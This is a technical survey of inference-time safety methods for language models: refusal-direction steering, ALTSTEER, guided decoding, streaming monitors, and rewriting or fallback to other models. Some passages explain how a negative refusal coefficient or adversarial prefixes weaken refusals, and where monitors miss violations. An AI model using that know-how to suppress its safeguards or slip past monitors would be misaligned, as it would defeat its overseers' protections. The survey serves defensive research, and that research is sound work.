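Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting averages. For refusal, they run the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, record the internal state at the same layer each time, and average the states in each group. Suppose the state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones. The refusal direction r would be (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because the two groups have the same average there.

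During generation, the software adds a multiple c of this direction to the current state h:

h′ = h + c × r

With c = 0.5, a state of (2, 3) becomes (4, 3), which is closer to the states that precede refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that a positive c makes a model refuse even harmless requests, while a negative c suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

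The effect of steering varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions increased refusals strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. In the one reasoning model that Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied in *Beyond a Single Direction*, refusal also depended on the written chain of thought, so steering alone had less influence.

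The choice of layer also matters. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) replaced parts of a model's internal state on a harmful prompt with the corresponding parts from a harmless one, and found that harmful output arises mainly in the late layers. The two methods below mostly intervene somewhat before the middle of the model, so the late layers receive a state that steering has already changed.

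### Steering towards safe content

In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) steer the model towards safe content, which is more useful than the refusals that adding a refusal direction produces. Their method, SafeSteer, uses a separate vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or physical harm. Each vector is the model's average internal state for safe text minus its average for unsafe text in that category. In one variant, they pair safe and unsafe examples and keep only the half of the pairs with the largest differences, because a small difference may mean that the model barely separates the harm from the topic.

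In one example, a user asks for insults for a pale person. Without steering, the model lists variations on "white as a sheet". With steering, it suggests asking whether the person is all right, or telling them to get some sunlight. The steered answer stays on the subject without refusing, although the advice about sunlight is still slightly rude.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3-8B with vectors made from two kinds of safe text: harmless questions written to match the harmful ones, and a general collection of harmless instructions. GPT-4 judged safety, and a reward model scored coherence on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4.

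| Category of harm | Unsafe responses, with either kind of safe text | Coherence, matched safe text | Coherence, general safe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 2.45 → 1.44 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 2.97 → 1.87 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

The zeros are less impressive where coherence fell by a full point, because garbled text is also harmless. The general safe text worked better, so developers don't have to write a matching safe question for every unsafe one. Llama-2-7B was harder to steer, and between 32% and 58% of its responses on a second dataset remained unsafe.

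Ghosh and colleagues say that SafeSteer is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Its typical failures include cases involving fictional stories and prompts that treat the model as a person.

### Refusing first and then offering an alternative

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeSteer still produced many stock refusals in a safety-trained version of Llama. The ALTSTEER method keeps the refusal and tries to make the rest of the response useful by combining two vectors, one for refusing and one for continuing constructively.

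The refusal vector is the model's average internal state for harmful prompts it refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts it answers. Both sets of prompts are harmful, so the difference should reflect the refusal more than the dangerous subject matter.

To compute the alternative vector, v_alt, Kwon and colleagues had the model respond to the same harmful requests both with a one-sentence refusal and with a longer refusal that added a reason and a safe suggestion. They then subtracted the model's average internal state for the short refusals from its average for the longer ones.

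Both styles are refusals, but v_alt may still overlap with the refusal vector v_ref. Kwon and colleagues remove the overlap, a step called orthogonalization:

v′_alt = v_alt − [(v_alt · v_ref) / (v_ref · v_ref)] v_ref

If v_ref is (4, 0) and v_alt is (1, 3), subtracting 4/16 of v_ref from v_alt gives (0, 3). Adding this vector moves the state towards an explanation without moving it along the refusal direction.

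A gate decides whether to steer at all. Before the model starts to write, the software calculates the cosine similarity between the internal state and the refusal vector, a measure of how closely they point the same way that runs from −1 to 1. It averages this over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l(x), v_ref,l)

If the average is above 0, steering is on for the whole response. Otherwise the model writes normally.

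The strengths of the two vectors change as the response gets longer. If i is the number of tokens written and T is the maximum length of 512, then

refusal strength = r₀ × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = a₀ × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama-3.1-8B, the starting strengths r₀ and a₀ are 1.5 and 1.0.

| Tokens written | Refusal strength | Alternative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
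| 128 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 0 | 2.0 |

The square root makes the strengths change fastest at the start, so half of the change happens in the first quarter of the maximum length. A 128-token response ends with the refusal vector still at half strength. In tests on 200 harmful prompts, the internal state stopped pointing towards refusal after about 25 tokens, around when Llama began phrases like "However, I can provide".

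Kwon and colleagues also tried other schedules with the gate turned off. On one benchmark, Llama refused and offered an alternative in 80% of responses with the standard schedule and 53% with fixed strengths. The rate fell to 12% when they used only the refusal vector for the first sentence and only the alternative vector afterwards, perhaps because the model often added nothing after a plain refusal. A schedule based on the model's internal state instead of the token count did slightly better than the standard one, at 83%, so the exact formula probably matters less than having both vectors active early.

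### More alternatives and more leaks

The main tests used 1,345 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the grader. Leakage is hazardous information that reaches the user through a response meant to be safe. Kwon and colleagues report it as a share of the responses that offered an alternative. The last row of the table multiplies that rate by the share of all responses that offered an alternative.

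| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | With ALTSTEER | Qwen2.5-7B | With ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Leakage among alternatives | 8.6% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Safe alternatives, share of all responses | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Leaking alternatives, share of all responses | 2.1% | 13.4% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

In Llama, safe alternatives almost tripled, but alternatives that leaked harmful information became more than six times as common. The model produced roughly one additional leak for every three or four additional safe alternatives. A developer might accept this tradeoff for questions about minor wrongdoing, but it would be terrible for questions about biological weapons.

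The method also does little to fix responses that would have been harmful. Its gate opens when the internal state already points towards refusal, so it mostly changes responses that would otherwise have been refusals. This fits the benchmark results, in which about 14% of Llama's responses neither refused nor offered an alternative, with or without steering. The extra leaks therefore added to the existing failures.

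Most of the leaking responses also contained a refusal. Only about 2% of the steered Llama's responses offered an alternative without refusing, so if the grader's labels are right, at least 11% both refused and leaked. A test that only counted refusals would have missed these leaks.

The grader seems fairly reliable on leaks, since its labels matched the majority of three human reviewers on 98% of 200 sampled alternatives. GPT-4o-mini, a stricter grader, flagged about twice as many leaks and put ALTSTEER's rate of safe alternatives at 51.9%, still well ahead of the other steering methods on Llama. However, "alternative" was defined broadly enough that a response could qualify just by explaining why the request was harmful. Even the better responses are mostly refusals with redirection rather than safe completions.

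Testing each vector separately in Llama shows what it contributes.

| Vectors used | Responses with an alternative | Leakage among alternatives | Safe alternatives, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

The alternative vector produces nearly all of the alternatives, and the refusal vector makes them safer. In one example, a user asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. With the alternative vector alone, Llama said it could not provide one, then offered a toy version of an attack. With both vectors, it offered advice on reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

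Qwen already offered alternatives in about nine out of ten responses, so it gained little, and its share of safe responses fell slightly. Mistral-7B had more room to improve, but the share of its responses that refused and offered an alternative rose only from 42% to 43% on one benchmark and from 38% to 49% on another. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the method depends on how well the model already represents constructive refusals. That would make it most useful for a model that can explain its refusals but usually doesn't.

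### Comparing ALTSTEER with SafeSwitch and SafeSteer

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed SafeSwitch, described in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, to act when the model is about to comply with a harmful request. Small classifiers read the internal state and estimate two probabilities:

P(unsafe response) = P(harmful request) × P(model complies)

If the product exceeds 0.5, the software adds a set of weights to the model's last step, which turns the internal state into token probabilities. These weights were trained on refusals with explanations. SafeSwitch raised the share of Llama's refusals that gave a reason and suggestions from 33% to 70%. It also made Llama over-refuse more, lowering its score on harmless requests that look harmful from 73.5 to 62.5, where higher is better.

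Kwon and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared the two methods. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model and method | Safe alternatives | Leakage among alternatives | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with SafeSwitch | 30.1% | 2.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama with ALTSTEER | 61.1% | 18.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen with SafeSwitch | 90.5% | 3.7% | 74.4% |
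| Qwen with ALTSTEER | 83.1% | 8.0% | 95.2% |

On Qwen, SafeSwitch did better on both measures for harmful prompts, but the model answered far fewer harmless ones. A developer choosing between the two methods would have to decide whether harmful answers or needless refusals do more damage in the product.

The comparison with SafeSteer needs more caution because one of the reported figures looks like a copying error. Kwon and colleagues report that Llama with SafeSteer offered alternatives in 92% of its responses on the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, exactly the same as with ALTSTEER. The unsteered model did so in only 16%, and on the other three benchmarks SafeSteer was within about two percentage points of the unsteered model. If the true figure is about 16%, SafeSteer's overall average is about 26%, not the reported 32%.

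### Most alarms may be false when harmful requests are rare

A gate that opens for harmless requests can ruin ordinary answers. Kwon and colleagues tested an earlier method, CAST, whose gate misclassified many mathematics problems as harmful requests. Llama's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST, but was 74.3% with ALTSTEER.

On Llama, ALTSTEER's gate opens for 76.5% of harmful prompts (its recall), and 95.9% of the prompts that open it are harmful (its precision). But precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, and they made up about 39% of this test set. In 1,000 prompts with that mix, the gate would open for about 301 of the 394 harmful prompts and 13 of the 606 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

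If 1% of a chatbot's 10,000 requests were harmful, the gate would open for about 77 of the 100 harmful requests and 211 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 27% of the requests that opened the gate would be harmful. The same calculation for the paper's other gates shows how much a small difference in the false alarm rate matters.

| Gate | Harmful prompts caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, test set | Alarms that are right, 1% harmful |
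|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all layers | 76.5% | 2.1% | 95.9% | 27% |
| Llama, last layer only | 88.8% | 8.9% | 86.6% | 9% |
| Qwen, all layers | 80.6% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 58% |

The last-layer gate was more accurate overall on the Llama test set, but Kwon and colleagues chose the all-layer gate because it disturbs fewer harmless requests, and the calculation supports that choice.

The false-alarm rate could also differ in ordinary conversation. The four harmful benchmarks would make up exactly the 39% share if the harmless prompts came from XSTest and the two mathematics tests. In that case, nearly nine in ten harmless prompts were mathematics problems, which should be easier to distinguish from harmful requests than questions about medicine or crime would be.

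When the gate wrongly flags a harmless request, the damage depends on how steering changes the answer. Steering did not change the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered. Making the push proportional to the evidence of harm can limit the damage further. The method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) measures how far the internal state lies along the refusal direction, compared with its average for neutral inputs, and adds a push of that size, or none if the result is negative. A harmless request that barely triggers the gate therefore gets only a slight push.

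### Side effects on safety

Steering can also reduce over-refusal. When a system gives a model retrieved documents, harmful text in a document can make the model refuse a harmless question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) steered the model towards states that had led to safe answers. This reduced needless refusals and preserved legitimate ones.

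But a vector that makes a model more willing to answer may also make it more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five ways of steering four small models away from over-refusal. Most had little effect on safety when the harmful requests were plain. When adversarial text came before the same requests, safety fell with every method in every model. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 55% of these prompts before steering and 25% to 36% afterwards.

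Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests produce internal states close to those of harmless ones, so steering a model towards answering harmless requests also steers it towards answering the disguised ones. Kwon and colleagues did not test ALTSTEER on such requests, but they did place a harmless exchange before the harmful request. The gate still opened for 89.5% of prompts, compared with 93.0% without the exchange.

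Some of this damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to learn which part of a steering vector weakens safety and remove it. One vector that controlled flattery raised the attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points. Removing a component learned from other vectors cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the intended effect on flattery. Removing a component learned for that specific vector eliminated the increase.

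### Scoring the next words for safety

A developer can also leave the internal state alone and change how the software picks each token. In guided decoding, a second model or a small classifier scores the candidates for safety. A simple version, which *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes, gives each candidate y the score

log p(y) + λ × safety(y)

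A larger λ gives safety more weight, and pushes the model towards refusals and harmless replies.

This changes the probability of every token, even when the response is already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off instead. A classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate V, the probability that the complete response will be safe if the model continues from a given token. The software discards candidate tokens with V below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

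Suppose that an answer about car theft has reached "Thieves often get in by". The numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Original probability | V | Probability after weighting, λ = 2 | Probability after filtering, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inserting | 60% | 0.2 | 33% | 0% |
| finding | 30% | 0.7 | 45% | 75% |
| trying | 10% | 0.9 | 22% | 25% |

With weighting, the model still produces the dangerous continuation a third of the time. The filter blocks that continuation, and the model can continue the sentence by mentioning unlocked doors.

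The filter will sometimes interfere with a response that would have been safe anyway. If the estimates of V were perfect, the share of safe responses affected would be at most

[c / (1 − c)] × average of (1 − p)/p

where c is the threshold, p is the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.8 at most 44%. Real estimates are imperfect, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses. The actual rate then stayed close to the chosen limit.

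In one experiment, they used these settings:

| Dataset | Harmless responses, no filter | Harmless responses, with filter | Limit on safe responses affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

The safety gains are substantial, but on HH-RLHF the filter could alter 45% of the safe responses. That is about 38% of all responses, or four safe responses altered for each additional safe one the filter produced. Some of these changes may be only a word or two, and the filtered responses stayed closer to the originals than those of competing methods. Another limitation is that, as in the RESET experiments, one model (here Llama-3.1-8B) both labelled the classifier's training data and graded the results.

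Guided decoding can reject a dangerous word before it enters the response, so there is nothing to delete. But if every candidate the software samples falls below the threshold, it has to take the least bad one. V also does not reward usefulness.

If another call to the model is acceptable, a developer can have the response rewritten after generation. When Kwon and colleagues had Llama rewrite its own bare refusals, it refused and offered an alternative on 89.8% of prompts in one benchmark, compared with 79.0% for ALTSTEER. Rewriting took an average of 1.6 calls per request across their tests.

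## Having a second model check and rewrite the draft

Activation steering requires access to a model's internal state, and backtracking requires extra training. To avoid changing the model that writes the response, a developer can have a second model check the draft. If the second model finds a problem, the software can stop the response, have a model rewrite it, or pass the request to a different model.

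### Training a monitor on unfinished text

Most safety classifiers judge complete responses. A monitor that works while the model is still writing has to judge fragments, so it needs training data that labels fragments as safe or unsafe. People often disagree about the exact token at which a response becomes unsafe, so developers generate these labels automatically.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team did this for its streaming monitor. In each unsafe training response, they look for the earliest token that meets two conditions:

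- When several language models complete the response from that point, at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
- A larger model judges the text so far to be unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.

They label everything before that token safe and everything from it onward unsafe. Without the larger model's judgment, harmless words could count as unsafe just because the models completing them tend to write harmful text.

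Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast harm from a partial response. The training target is the average harm score of 16 possible completions, four from each of four models.

Suppose an unsafe answer about car theft begins "Thieves often get in by", and 12 of 16 completions explain how to defeat a lock while the other 4 mention unlocked doors.

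| Labelling method | Label for the opening words |
|---|---|
| Copy the label of the whole response | Unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, because 75% is below the threshold and the words are harmless so far |
| StreamGuard | 0.75 |

Copying the final label is the simplest method, but Kavumba and colleagues point out that it would mark even an opening "The" as unsafe.

### How early a monitor catches a violation

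To test the timing, the Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe responses. Kavumba and colleagues used this set to compare the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two monitors, with Qwen3Guard in its strict mode. Both monitors flag a response only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe, which prevents some false alarms.

| Monitor | Flagged by the end of the unsafe sentence | Flagged later | Never flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
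|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The last column is measured on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones. It matters because a monitor could get a perfect score on the 813 unsafe responses by flagging every response at the first word. StreamGuard's advantage doesn't come from flagging more responses of every kind.

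An alarm counts as on time if it comes at the end of the unsafe sentence, but a user watching the text appear may have read nearly all of that sentence by then. In 91% of the examples, the unsafe sentence was the first sentence, so the results are weak evidence about long answers that become unsafe near the end.

Chains of reasoning are harder to monitor because they are informal and loosely structured. Qwen3Guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of 569 responses that included the model's reasoning.

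Computing speed is less of a problem. The monitors took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a model writing 25 tokens a second takes 40 milliseconds per token. But checking every token means judging many half-finished phrases. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the text at the end of each sentence instead. The user sees only sentences that have passed, and the model writes the next sentence during the check. At 25 tokens a second, a 20-token first sentence would appear after about 0.8 seconds plus the time for the check.

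### Repairing the text after an alarm

A monitor can only flag a problem. If the software then stops the model, the user gets a partial response or a stock refusal. Zhao and colleagues connected their monitor to the rollback and self-criticism system that Hu and colleagues designed.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with a 40-token buffer and up to five repair attempts. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model to be safer, using a reward that combined Qwen3Guard's safety classification with a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. The table shows the share of responses that a larger Qwen model classified as safe.

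| Version of Qwen3-4B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| With monitoring and repair | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| With safety training | 86.5% | 83.4% |

Repairing drafts with a second model worked nearly as well as training the original model when that model answered directly, but much less well when it reasoned first. The comparison may favor training because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. Training also lowered the reasoning version's score on a difficult science test from 55.9 to 51.2, a drop that a developer avoids by leaving the model unchanged.

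The repairs also made users wait for an average of 70 tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or about three and four seconds respectively at 25 tokens a second. Response quality improved in both modes, according to the same Qwen grader.

Repairing a draft only after an alarm also preserves the quality of ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues tested a method that lowers the scores of tokens favored by a deliberately unsafe model. When they applied it to every token at full strength, 6.6% of responses were harmful and almost none beat GPT-4o's answers in a quality comparison. Applying it only after an alarm reduced harmful responses to 4.6% and raised the win rate against GPT-4o to 49.6%.

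A repair can fail, however, which makes it riskier than stopping. Let u be the share of drafts that are unsafe, m the share of those that the monitor misses, and f the share of repairs that produce another unsafe response. The share of unsafe responses that reach users is

u × [m + (1 − m) × f]

Suppose 10% of drafts are unsafe, the monitor misses 5% of those, and 10% of the unsafe drafts it catches are still unsafe after rewriting. About 1.5% of responses then reach users unsafe. Stopping the response after every alarm, instead of rewriting it, cuts this to 0.5%. A developer can also let fewer failed rewrites through by checking each one and stopping if every attempt fails, but the monitor may miss the same kind of violation again.

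### Rewriting a finished draft

Another option is to wait for the complete draft and have a separate model correct it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to do this. Each training example contains a question x, an original answer a and a corrected answer c. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, and left answers alone if they already met the standard. The training minimizes

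−log p(c | x, a)

Before learning to edit, the corrector learns to copy by training on examples in which the "corrected" answer is identical to the original. Correcting an answer is easier than writing one from scratch, so the corrector can be much smaller than the model it corrects. It also works with closed models, because it needs only the text they produce.

Ji and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter corrector on 11 models, all now old. On two safety datasets, it improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%. The much larger helpfulness figure in the paper's abstract, 68.9%, is the average for two other datasets, which test empathy and reasoning about dialogue.

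The benefits depended heavily on the original model. For Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, harmlessness improved by 47.0% and 70.7% on the two safety datasets. Llama2-70B-Chat already had safety training, and its harmlessness improved by only 2.4% and 4.1%. Its helpfulness rose by 5.2% on one dataset and fell by 6.6% on the other. For GPT-4, helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, partly because the corrector added information where GPT-4 had simply refused to answer.

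A developer can also rewrite only the refusals, as Kwon and colleagues did for comparison with ALTSTEER. A simple rule flags short responses that contain phrases such as "I can't" but no constructive words such as "however" or "instead". The same model then gets the request and its refusal, with an instruction to add a related safe guideline. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused and offered an alternative.

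| Benchmark | Original model | Rewriting | ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 34.1% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| AdvBench | 12.9% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0% | 87.0% | 81.0% |

The averages, weighted by the number of prompts, are 23% for the original model, 78% for rewriting and 72% for ALTSTEER. ALTSTEER therefore achieved about nine-tenths of rewriting's improvement with one model call instead of an average of 1.6.

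That figure probably overstates the overhead of rewriting in practice. The tests used harmful prompts, and about 61% of them triggered a second call. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless and would trigger one only if the model refused them unnecessarily. The discarded draft is also short. A ten-token refusal takes 0.4 seconds to write at 25 tokens a second.

The comparison covers only the form of the response. Kwon and colleagues don't report a leakage rate for rewriting, although asking a model to make a refusal more helpful could cause leaks, as steering did.

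### Handing over partway through an answer

A model can also finish an answer that another model started. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, designed such a system for speed, not safety. A tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch writes the first four to eight words, and a large model in the cloud writes the rest. On test hardware, a model with 28 million parameters produced its first token in 45 milliseconds, while a cloud model can take several seconds.

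The user sees the opening immediately and the software can't withdraw it, so the large model has to turn a bad opening into a safe answer. When someone asked about the best way to pirate music, the small model began "The best way to get individual tracks in". The large model continued "nice quality is to purchase them legally", which redirected the user without breaking off the sentence.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly. The small model explicitly refused 31. Of the other 49, the large model steered 33 to a harmless end, such as a refusal or a safer alternative. The remaining 16, or 20% of the full set, were failures. Cheng and colleagues did not test the large model alone, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from the small model's openings.

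On ordinary questions, the large model had to correct longer openings more often: 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. In a study with 15 people, participants preferred corrections that blended into the answer and liked those labelled "Correction:" least. A label may still be better after dangerous advice, because the user needs to know that what they just read was wrong.

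### Passing a blocked request to another model

When Anthropic's safety classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the software can rerun it on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, biology and chemistry requests may go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger the switch.

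Automatic switching to a less capable model is on by default. According to Anthropic, if an Opus 5 user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to the less capable model. Developers receive a refusal that names the policy area and can set up an automatic retry. This fallback applies when a separate classifier blocks the request, which Anthropic distinguishes from Claude itself declining.

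Switching models doesn't guarantee a safe completion, because the replacement might answer in full, answer in part or refuse. Switching makes most sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, since a weaker model may be less able to give dangerous help. False alarms also do less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This may be one reason Anthropic can accept safeguards that it describes as intentionally broad.

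Users still need to know which model they are getting. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a backlash against silent downgrades in Fable 5, after which Anthropic changed course. Researchers need the same information, or they could mistake a weaker model's answers for those of the model they meant to test. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each response, according to its documentation (UK AISI, *Fallbacks*).

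### Choosing where to check and what to rewrite

A developer has to decide where to put the check, what should trigger a rewrite, whether to give the rewriting model the unsafe draft, and how long users can wait. These choices determine what happens when nothing detects a violation.

| Design | Where the check sits | What triggers the change | Whether the rewriter sees the unsafe text | Wait for the user | Effect of an undetected violation |
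|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and rollback | During writing | An alarm from the monitor | Yes, when criticizing the draft | The buffer, plus any repairs | The user reads it, and the model continues from it |
| Aligner | After the draft | Every draft goes to the corrector | Yes | The whole draft, then the start of the correction | The corrector may copy it |
| Rewriting refusals | After the draft | A short refusal | No, only the refusal | The draft, then any rewrite | The user receives the unsafe draft unchanged |
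| Small model, then large model | At the handover | The large model's reading of the opening | Yes, and so does the user | Almost none | The large model may complete the harmful answer |
| Fallback to another model | Before or during the response | A block by a classifier | Apparently not, since it gets the original request | The time until the replacement starts writing | The stronger model's answer reaches the user |

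As with resetting, a rewriter that sees the draft might repeat its dangerous details. Aligner may be especially prone to this because its training begins with copying drafts.

A developer can combine several checks, but this may give less protection than expected. Kavumba and colleagues used a version of Qwen3Guard to score the completions that StreamGuard learned from, so the two monitors probably miss many of the same violations. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 0.4% of the unsafe responses in the timing test, but the actual share is probably higher.

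## Measuring whether a redirected answer is safe and useful

A one-line refusal can pass a safety test, so to find out whether a redirected answer also helps the user, a researcher has to:

1. choose prompts that call for different amounts of help
2. score each answer for safety
3. score it for helpfulness
4. combine the two scores
5. compare a sample of the scores with human judgments

A mistake at any of these steps can change which model looks better.

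### What refusal and attack rates miss

Two common measures are the refusal rate (the share of prompts a model declines) and the attack success rate. Suppose four models answer the question about car thieves differently.

| Answer | Refusal? | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | Yes | No |
| Apology for leaving out details, then a safe overview | Probably yes | No |
| The same overview without the apology | No | No |
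| Full operating instructions | No | Yes |

The attack success rate is the same for the one-line refusal and the overview, whether or not the overview includes an apology. The refusal rate counts the overview as a refusal, like the one-line refusal, if it includes an apology. Otherwise, it counts the overview as a non-refusal, like the dangerous instructions.

*OR-Bench* (2024), a large benchmark of over-refusal, calls refusal "a false binary" because a model can avoid giving the harmful answer without refusing. But its grading scheme still counts a response as a refusal if it declines and then offers alternatives.

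*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) used this scheme to test models that describe images. When the images contained harmful text, GPT-5-Nano's refusal rate was 14.5%, of which safe completions made up 12.9 percentage points. GPT-4.1's refusal rate was 70.4%, of which safe completions made up only 0.2 points. The refusal rate alone would not show this difference.

Researchers are still building refusal benchmarks, such as *BioTIER* (2026) for biological risks. These benchmarks are suitable for requests that a model should refuse, but not for comparing partial answers.

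### Averaging helpfulness over safe answers only

Yuan and colleagues scored both safety and helpfulness, but averaged helpfulness only over safe answers to avoid mixing the two. The drawback is a selection effect. If two models give unsafe answers to different prompts, their helpfulness averages cover different prompts.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Each model answers ten prompts, and helpfulness runs from 1 to 4.

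| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy prompts | Safe, helpfulness 4 | Safe, helpfulness 4 |
| Five hard prompts | Safe, helpfulness 2 | Unsafe |
| Average helpfulness of safe answers | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average on a scale from 0 to 1, with unsafe answers scoring 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Model B's average helpfulness over safe answers is one point higher than Model A's, although none of its safe answers was more helpful than Model A's answer to the same prompt. Model B gave unsafe answers to the hard prompts, so its average excludes them.

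In OpenAI's controlled experiment, the selection effect probably made safe-completion training look less helpful on dual-use prompts than it was. The safe-completion model was safer, so its helpfulness average included more prompts that are hard to help with safely. The two models were about equally safe on malicious prompts, so the selection effect is unlikely to explain the large gain in helpfulness there.

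OpenAI's human reviewers compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the one with the better balance of safety and helpfulness. Comparing models only on prompts that both answered safely would have left out the prompts on which they differ most. The reviewers chose the safe-completion model's answer much more often.

Giving every unsafe answer a score of 0 also avoids the problem and reverses the ranking in the example. But a dangerous answer may then score no worse than a useless one, so researchers still need to report safety separately.

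### Testing three versions of the same task

Uppaal and colleagues also score unsafe answers as zero in *OpenSafeIntent*, a benchmark that tests whether a model adjusts its help to the user's apparent intent. It has 115 sets of seven prompts (805 in total). Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

For example, a set could be about getting into a locked car without the key. In the benign version, a driver has left the keys inside. In the malicious version, the user wants to take a neighbour's car. In the dual-use version, the user doesn't say whose car it is.

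Matching the prompts in this way matters because unrelated prompts differ in more than intent. If the malicious prompts in a test are also more technical, a model may respond differently to them for that reason alone.

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, starting from topics in an existing safety dataset and adding others to cover seven kinds of harm and six types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each prompt's intent and whether the versions of a task matched. GPT-5.4 then rewrote prompts with the wrong intent, and the researchers discarded sets that still failed. Four people reviewed the finished sets and agreed that every set kept to one topic. In 97.8% of their judgments, the dual-use prompt had plausible benign and malicious uses.

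Each answer gets a safety score S of 0 or 1 and a helpfulness score H, which Uppaal and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Its utility is

U = S × H

This resembles OpenAI's training reward, except that S has no intermediate values. The main metrics combine these scores across the three versions of each task.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean safety | Average of S over all three versions of every task |
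| Triplet safety | Average of S(benign) × S(dual-use) × S(malicious) over all tasks |
| Mean utility | Average of U over all three versions of every task |
| Worst-case utility | Average over all tasks of the lower of U(benign) and U(dual-use) |

Worst-case utility leaves out malicious prompts because a model often cannot help much with them safely. Triplet safety is the share of tasks on which the model was safe in all three versions. It can separate models that have the same mean safety, as in this example with ten tasks:

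| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model fails | All three versions of two tasks | One version of six tasks |
| Safe answers | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Mean safety | 80% | 80% |
| Triplet safety | 80% | 40% |

Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

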